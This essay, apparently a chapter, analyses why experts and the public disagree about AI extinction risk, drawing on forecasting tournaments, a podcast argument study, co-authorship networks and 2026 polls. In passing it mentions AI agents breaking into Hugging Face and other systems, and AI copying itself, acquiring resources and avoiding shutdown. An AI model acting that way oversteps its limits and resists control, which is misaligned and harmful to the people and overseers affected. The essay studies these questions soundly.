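People who fear a catastrophe complain in turn that a focus on present harms distracts from it. According to Bristow and colleagues, they worry that dealing only with algorithmic harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Each side's complaint depends on its own view of whether a catastrophe is coming.

The reverse charge also depends on a version of the third premise, that effort now going into addressing biased software would otherwise go into preparing for a loss of control. This version is no easier to believe. A civil rights foundation that stopped funding work on facial recognition would more likely fund other civil rights work than research on deceptive AI.

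There is even less evidence about this charge than about the original one. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, so they could test whether such stories make people less worried about extinction, but the results they discuss are about whether stories of extinction make people less worried about immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in campaigning and policy, argue from message tests that the public becomes more concerned about AI when it hears about jobs, relationships and mental health than when it hears about extinction. If they are right, talking about present harms may be the best way to win support for any regulation of AI. But voters who want their jobs protected do not necessarily want anyone to check whether a model is hiding its intentions.

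Newsom's veto is the closest to a real case. He objected partly because the bill focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could do just as much damage. California didn't pass a law on catastrophic risk from advanced models until the following year. But he also feared burdening the state's AI companies, and nobody outside his office can say which reason mattered more.

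The two aims would still conflict in some ways even with plenty of money and attention for both. Some people who work on extinction risk have wanted only a few closely watched companies to build the most advanced models, because fewer competitors would mean less of a race. That would give more power to companies that Gebru and Hanna already consider too powerful.

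## Where experts on AI risk part ways

How much attention extinction deserves depends partly on how likely it is, and experts' estimates vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun has put it below 1%. Both have worked on AI for years and can read the same research, so it isn't obvious why their estimates differ so much.

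Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, divide the premises of an argument into five types:

- Factual: what is true now, such as "AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026".
- Forecast: what will be true, such as "AI will do most scientific research by 2040".
- Causal: what leads to what, such as "training on human feedback gives a model human goals".
- Definitional: what a word covers, such as "a system that nobody can switch off is out of control".
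- Evaluative: what is good or bad, such as "losing control of the future would be terrible even if everyone lived in comfort".

The type of disagreement affects what could end it. Records can settle a factual disagreement and experiments can narrow a causal one, but it may take decades to find out whether a forecast was right. If people disagree about values, more evidence may not help.

### What podcast guests disagree about

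Koçak and colleagues collected the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. The researchers used language models for nearly all the reading. DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude completed each task independently, then OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers with the source and made the final decision.

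The models summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the summary into conclusions and supporting premises. They also added unstated premises that a speaker's argument depended on. This produced 1,943 conclusions, typically with about five premises each. Existential risk was the subject of 209 conclusions, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

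Next, the models paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They labeled the two conclusions incompatible in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. They then searched those pairs for premises that contradicted each other, and separated "root" disagreements from ones that would disappear if the speakers settled a root disagreement.

Guests state far more facts than forecasts, so a simple count could overstate the importance of factual disagreements. Koçak and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of root disagreements with its share of all premises. The table gives averages across pairs and includes the guests' arguments about jobs for comparison.

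| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of premises | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk are about causes and forecasts. Guests disagreed about facts only half as often as expected from the number of facts they cited, and they also disagreed about values less than expected. The few remaining disagreements are about definitions.

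The method can find disagreements about values when a debate contains them. When guests discussed AI companions, about a third of their disagreements were about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, said that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute her measurements, but he considered human company better in itself. That debate was small, though, so the high share of disagreements about values could be due to chance.

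### LeCun and Yampolskiy

On the podcast, LeCun said that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that developers can manage them by improving AI gradually and building countermeasures. He argued that people's own AI assistants will block attempts to manipulate them with AI, much as spam filters block junk mail. He also said that new techniques spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

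Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that someone would have to write the most complex software ever made, with no bugs, and keep it bug-free for a century or more while it modified itself. He added that there is no second chance with an existential risk.

The models identified seven points of disagreement and traced them to three roots. The first was a forecast about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and four of the other disagreements depended on it. The second was a causal question about whether many well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. The third was whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that nobody survives. The models classified this third question as factual, but it could just as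 well count as causal. Reclassifying it would strengthen the main result, that people disagree more about causes than about facts.

Koçak and colleagues conclude that Yampolskiy and LeCun's disagreement was not about values, because both regard extinction as unacceptable. But Yampolskiy denied that anyone can guarantee safety, while LeCun said that people can manage the risk, and they could both be right. People cross bridges even though nobody can guarantee that a bridge will never fall. How much safety to demand before building something is partly a question of values, and the two men may disagree about that while agreeing about extinction.

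The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 guests, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. Ten optimists saw no credible route to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued, much as Steven Pinker had in *Enlightenment Now*, that a machine designed by people rather than shaped by evolution would lack the drives that might make it dangerous.

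One podcast is a narrow sample, and its host chooses the guests. The interviews also span eight years. One pair on jobs, for example, compares the investor Ray Dalio in 2019 with Sam Altman in 2023. Some of the disagreement about forecasts may therefore exist only because some guests spoke before ChatGPT was released and others spoke after.

Two people checked the extracted arguments of thirty speakers, but otherwise the results rely on the models' judgement. This matters most for values, because speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated and the models had to infer them. The study also covers only the reasons people gave in public, and a guest who distrusts AI companies may still give a technical argument on air.

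### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had the two sides question each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

Eleven sceptics and eleven people worried about AI took part. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of short-term predictions. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the worried participants. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, everyone read background material, made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on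 the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, so the arguments had less effect than even these small changes suggest. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the worried was 2.4%.

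Both groups could list the other side's main arguments fairly well, so simple misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' summary of the worried group's case left out that group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

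These two starting points can lead to very different estimates, even when each step sounds reasonable. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance. Multiplying them gives about a 0.1% chance of extinction. If survival instead requires five things to go right, each with a 95% chance, the same method gives a 77% chance of survival and a 23% chance of catastrophe. These figures are illustrative, but they are close to the two groups' opening forecasts. It would help the two groups to agree on which outcome needs explaining before they argue about any single step.

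### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organisers came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

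Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect much chance of raising that estimate to 1%. If she saw a 20% chance of ending up at 1%, her estimate today would have to be at least 0.2%. So a sceptic may be open to persuasion and still expect to learn little from any particular question.

The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them, so they weren't in denial. The break-ins of 2026 are roughly that kind of evidence, and it would be worth asking the same 22 people for new forecasts.

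The groups agreed surprisingly well about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that over the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

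Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to broader views of how the world works. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried participants reasoned from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived, and thought humanity would be in similar danger once AI was much more capable than people. It is not obvious which generalisation, if either, applies to AI.

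Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent evidence that the disagreement isn't mainly moral. It supports their claim less than they suggest, because the participants forecast whether something would happen, and people with different values can give the same probability. The discussion also suggests that people with very different forecasts may want similar policies. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

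Adversarial collaborations often end without anyone switching sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in one whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Forecasts that have come due

All the sceptics had taken part in an earlier contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants earned rewards for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

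By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Across four tests of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

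The experts' better forecasts on AI are a weaker reason to trust them than they seem, because the experts may simply expect faster progress in general, which would have helped them on AI and hurt them on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change.

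The forecasters who were most accurate on short-term questions were no more or less worried about existential risk than the rest, so neither side can cite the results as evidence that better forecasters agree with it. The results also can't show who is right about 2100, since someone can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about what a superintelligence would do.

Superforecasters have since come to largely agree with experts on how fast AI is advancing. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026 in which both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimates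 of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts had.

The next round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Expectations about progress therefore explain part of the spread in experts' estimates, but even forecasters told to assume rapid progress disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act in time.

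### What surveys of experts can show

Some worried researchers think sceptics just haven't encountered the arguments. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by surveying 111 people, most of them academic machine learning researchers. One question concerned "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well.

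Respondents tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an agent that people may not be able to control. Those who saw it as a tool were less familiar with AI safety terms. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which covers methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

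Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks, and safety researchers learn the terms at work. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

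Field also gave each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. None had a clear effect on respondents' opinions. One short text shows little about what a thorough education would do, but the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their opinions barely changed either. Ignorance may be why some researchers give the danger little thought, but well-informed people disagree for other reasons.

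The survey did find some common ground. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. However, only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety were probably more likely to do so. Depending on how the other 90% would have answered, the true figure for the first statement could be anywhere from about 8% to about 98%, though neither extreme is plausible.

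Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, published a much larger survey in January 2024. They heard from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they had contacted. The answers depended heavily on the wording. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Other respondents were asked about the same outcome caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The first question already covers that case, so the second probability can't be higher.

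Wording also changed the forecasts of progress. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. Since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, many respondents can't have been reporting a settled view.

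Experts' estimates also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, participants judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count. The institute's 2026 panel, in which the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2100, was asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity.

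*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The result doesn't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

Two essays published in April 2025 show that people can agree about the next few years and still disagree sharply about what follows. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and the slow process of adopting those products. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners had rearranged the buildings and the work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, with people keeping control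 through ordinary measures such as monitoring and audits. In "AI 2027", AI systems take over AI research and improve so fast that people lose control of them.

In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", attended a two-day workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, couldn't find any. Carlini then brought the two teams together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, which lists eleven points of agreement.

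Both teams thought AI systems might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI systems shouldn't control critical infrastructure. They also wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that could notice if a company's AI began improving rapidly in secret.

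Some of what the teams agree on is nearly true by definition. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people at virtually everything. They agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI arrives, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. Someone who thinks strong AGI can't possibly arrive that soon could still accept the second statement.

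They also agreed on at least one forecast that was wrong. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Within about a year of the essay's publication in November 2025, an AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which at least counts as a discovery in mathematics.

The main remaining disagreement is about what drives AI progress. "AI 2027" predicts that once AI can do AI research, progress will accelerate dramatically. When the joint essay was written, its three co-writers from the "AI 2027" team had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building strong AGI would require long experience in the real world, which faster research can't replace. They expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

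*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* has a section on why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. If research by AI triggers an explosion of progress, the world may change within a few years, but if bottlenecks hold progress back, the change may take generations. Averaging the dates would describe a future that neither side's reasoning predicts. The teams planned to develop measurements that could distinguish the two paths early, which is difficult while both sides expect nearly the same things in the near term.

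### How the same evidence can drive people apart

The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that, under certain conditions, perfectly rational people can't agree to disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that these people must reason by Bayes' rule, start from the same probabilities, and share full knowledge of one another's current estimates and rationality. Real people rarely start from the same probabilities, and they may also disagree about what a piece of evidence means.

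Suppose a company catches its AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, stops them and publishes an honest report. Ann thinks that early, visible failures like this are twice as likely in a world where people will fix AI's faults in time. Ben thinks they are twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, because they show how hard AI is to control. Each multiplies the odds of catastrophe by what the report implies on their own view:

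- Ann: 1 to 99 × 1/2 = 1 to 198, so her estimate falls from 1% to about 0.5%.
- Ben: 1 to 4 × 2 = 1 to 2, so his estimate rises from 20% to about 33%.

Both accept every fact in the report, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. Yet the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to almost 33, and more reports like it would drive them further apart. To make progress, they would have to argue about whether visible failures lead people to fix AI in time, since their numbers depend on the answer.

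People who start with different estimates can more easily reach agreement if they interpret the evidence the same way. The final medians in the 2023 project were 0.12% and 20%. If both sides then saw something they considered ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, their estimates would rise to about 1% and 71%, much further apart in percentage points. After five independent pieces of evidence that strong, both estimates would be above 99%, though few people would want to wait for so many warnings.

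Failure to converge therefore doesn't prove that anyone is stubborn. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) do suspect that some participants in the 2022 tournament were looking for confirmation of what they already believed. Those who worried most about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong, but not about the near future. They also overestimated how worried other people were. Both findings are better evidence of bias than the lack of agreement, although someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2030 would also make ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones.

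A single probability can also hide how much a person doesn't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side has a star, two don't, and nobody has seen the other three. Someone who counts only the known star would put the chance of rolling one at one in six, while someone who counts every side that could have a star would say four in six. They would seem to disagree sharply, even though they know the same things about the die.

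## How far researchers and the public are polarised

People can disagree widely about a risk without being polarised. The word "polarisation" has at least three meanings, and each calls for different evidence.

Opinions are polarised when they gather at two opposite ends, with few in between. Suppose a hundred people rate the danger of AI from 0 to 10. Opinion is as polarised as it can be if fifty say 0 and fifty say 10, and not polarised at all if everyone says 5, though the average is 5 in both cases. An even split on a yes-or-no question could come from strong views on both sides or from people who only slightly favour one answer.

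Segregation means that two groups have little to do with each other, for example because they work, publish or socialise separately. Sorting is a related process in which people's opinions line up with a group they already belong to, such as a political party, without necessarily becoming more extreme.

Affective polarisation is growing dislike between groups, whether or not their opinions differ. Supporters of two football clubs, for example, may agree about almost everything and still loathe each other.

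### What researchers think their colleagues think

Some of the best evidence about opinion within a research field predates ChatGPT. In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked language-technology researchers whether they agreed with about thirty disputed statements and how many of their colleagues they expected to agree (*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, 2022). The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5% of all those who had done so.

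About half of respondents (51%) agreed that a text-only model could understand language, and the average prediction of that share was 49%. Only 17% agreed that existing methods, scaled up with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. The average prediction for that statement was 47%, the largest error in the survey. Researchers who wrote papers attacking this belief were therefore mostly addressing people who already rejected it.

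The accurate prediction about understanding is weak evidence that respondents knew their colleagues' views. Respondents chose one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Random guesses would average 50%, which is nearly right for any evenly split question. The 47% for scaling may also reflect ignorance as much as a shared false belief, since the guesses varied widely. Either way, most respondents didn't know how many colleagues agreed with them. Those who said they were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average.

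About 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The figure was 46% among women and 53% among people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority. These figures do not fit well with the stereotype that privileged men fear catastrophe while everyone else worries about present harms. Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups may be more pessimistic because technology already harms them disproportionately.

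Opinions on related questions didn't always go together. About 23% of respondents thought AI could plausibly transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution but didn't think artificial general intelligence should be a priority for their field.

The survey probably makes opinion look more divided than it was, because it deliberately had no neutral answer and respondents were instructed to choose a side even if they had only a slight preference. It also over-represented Americans, and 37% of respondents had heard about it on Twitter. Its figures are from 2022, and the models released since then may have changed many minds.

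### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller looked for segregation in co-authorship records. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those matching at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers that were not really about either subject. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

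Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched, so 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and only 9.5% mixed. They scored authors in the same way, then built a network of the 4,564 who had at least two papers, linking co-authors. They report that 83.1% of the links joined authors on the same side.

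This figure is weaker evidence of near-total separation than it seems, because with two groups of similar size, about half the links would be within a group even if people chose their co-authors at random. The figure is also partly circular, because an author's side depends on the same papers that create the links. When two people write a pure safety paper together, both their scores move towards safety. An author with a pure safety record and one with a pure ethics record can't be linked at all, since no paper could belong in both records.

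The links between the two sides must therefore involve people who have used both vocabularies. These people make up 51% of the authors in the network, and the calculation apparently assigned each of them to one side. So Roytburg and Miller can't be right that the 83.1% describes collaboration between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". They did find that the figure was significantly higher than in networks where they had randomly shuffled the authors' labels. But shuffling also removes the circularity, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% is due to that circularity.

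They also argue that very few people connect AI safety with AI ethics. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, in which A has written with B, who has written with C. The best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58.0% of these chains, but the figure was still 52.9% after the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people connecting the network, as they do in any research network, and has little to do with safety and ethics.

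A third result is better evidence of a gap. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The two groups are further apart than expected by chance, though not enormously.

The study leaves out preprints and blog posts, where a lot of safety research first appears. Much of the work it includes is technical research on making models reliable. The study of harm to Black communities found that very few safety papers mention catastrophe, so a map of safety papers poorly represents the people who argue about extinction.

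### Two literatures and four ways to deal with the divide

Researchers can study similar problems without working together. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers, all from two specialist conferences, with those of 1,780 safety papers, most from the websites of laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. They used software to turn each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that texts on similar subjects had similar lists.

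AI safety and AI ethics papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper. The researchers add that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same, which could explain some of the recent change.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both worry that nobody can explain what AI systems do. Ethics researchers ask whether a person turned down by an automated system gets an explanation they can act on. Safety researchers more often examine a network's internal workings so that they can monitor and control it. Both groups also study misleading benchmarks, weak governance and the malicious use of AI. Some subjects are studied almost exclusively by one group, such as the use of algorithms to manage workers by ethics researchers and collusion between AI agents by safety researchers.

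Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also describe four ways in which people deal with the tension between the fields. The four differ in how directly people address the tension and in whether anything constructive comes of it:

- Radical confrontation: people try to discredit the other side, sometimes by attacking its members personally.
- Disengagement: they avoid the subject, for instance by asking everyone to focus on the technical work.
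- Compartmentalised coexistence: they share a conference but hold parallel sessions, on the understanding that one group handles fairness and the other handles alignment.
- Critical bridging: they state their disagreements openly and look for particular problems to work on together.

They recommend critical bridging but didn't count how often each of these happens. The gap in the co-author network is weak evidence of confrontation, because people who never write together may just work on different things.

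Bristow and colleagues argue that the picture of two camps is a caricature. It leaves out security professionals, open-source developers and most people outside rich countries, and people on both the political left and right take uncontrollable AI seriously. Bristow and colleagues do accept that some differences are real. Safety researchers generally think people will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in their values, with safety researchers mostly aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics researchers giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

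Both claims can be true, because groups can differ on average even if many of their members don't fit the description. Bristow and colleagues worry about sorting, where opinions come in fixed packages, so that a person who mentions biased hiring software seems to be stating a view on superintelligence too. They encourage people to become "surprising validators", who say publicly when the other side is right or their own side is wrong. This is easier for people who know how many of their colleagues privately agree, and many of the researchers surveyed in 2022 didn't know.

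### Hostility and the fight over expertise

No survey appears to have measured how safety and ethics researchers feel about one another, so the evidence of dislike is mostly anecdotal. Scott Aaronson has remarked that the two communities despise each other. Bristow and colleagues thanked their commenters without naming them and withheld some references to protect individuals, evidently because they thought being named might cause someone trouble. This precaution doesn't show how common hostility is. Public quarrels don't show it either, because good relations between researchers are rarely reported.

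Many of these quarrels are about who counts as an expert. In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this kind of dispute "boundary work", meaning the effort to draw a line between real science and everything else. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who described science differently depending on which rival he wanted to keep out. Tyndall stressed that science was useful and rested on observation when he compared it with religion, but that it was theoretical and needed no practical justification when he compared it with engineering.

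An exchange in May 2023 shows boundary work on both sides of the AI debate. Geoffrey Hinton had just left Google, and CNN asked him about Timnit Gebru and others who had clashed with the company earlier. He said their concerns were less "existentially serious" than the prospect of machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former organiser of protests at Google, replied in Fast Company that Hinton had not shown up when Gebru and others were taking risks. She also objected to the idea that the harm AI already does to women, Black people and insecure workers is not existential.

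Hinton draws the boundary by the size of the danger, which puts people who study superintelligence at the centre. Whittaker draws it partly by who spoke up when doing so was risky, which puts Gebru at the centre. She also uses "existential" more broadly than he does. Bristow and colleagues note that ethics researchers often apply the word to threats to particular people or communities, while safety researchers use it for human extinction.

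Each boundary favours the person who drew it, but that doesn't make either person wrong. Hinton's conduct at Google may reflect on his courage, but it has no bearing on whether people could lose control of AI. His ranking of dangers is incomplete, because how much a danger matters also depends on how likely it is. The idea of boundary work helps separate claims about AI from claims about who deserves a hearing, but it can't settle either kind of claim.

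### What the public thinks

In September 2026, American pollsters asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The least worried group is the smallest, whereas in a polarised public the largest groups would be at the two ends.

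The question's wording makes it easy to express concern, since it refers to "future" systems that "could potentially" threaten survival. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could reasonably say they were somewhat concerned. In the same poll, people were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous agents doing so (33%).

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five other surveys because he distrusts any single wording. He included only those that had recruited people at random, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a properly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%.

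More people were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. The concerned group was about twice as large as the excited group when Pew first asked in 2021, and is now more than five times as large. Strong opinions were also mostly negative. In an Ipsos survey, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good.

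The public seems much less divided than the commentators, who often argue about whether to ban the most advanced AI systems or build them as fast as possible. Few Americans want AI to develop faster. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, only 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and 27% said the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

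Most people don't want a complete halt. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing AI development and 30% chose stopping it until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

Some of this agreement is shallow. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important to have "guardrails" for AI, but even Donald Trump, who opposes strict regulation, says he doesn't mind guardrails. The 86% who would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" is a more meaningful result, because that question included a drawback.

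American opinion is a poor guide to the rest of the world. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Daily use evidently doesn't stop people worrying about AI, though richer countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways that might explain the pattern.

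### Are Americans sorting by party?

Democrats and Republicans lean the same way on some questions, but Democrats are more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found one of the wider gaps between the parties, which the table shows alongside two others.

| Opinion | When asked | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
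| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, in Roser) | June 2026 | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, in Labow) | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov) | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The gap appears to have tripled over the summer, which could be because the three questions were worded differently. It may also have grown in response to events between June and late September, when the public learned of the Hugging Face attack, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Trump called the danger a hoax.

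According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. The latest figures are 61% and 44%, so the gap grew because liberals became much more worried while conservatives hardly changed. YouGov recruits from people who sign up, the kind of sample Roser left out, but a change over time within the same kind of sample is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

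Opinion on AI therefore seems to have begun to divide by party, but the divide is far from complete. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about the environment and about competition with other countries. About 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails, which also suggests that caution is popular.

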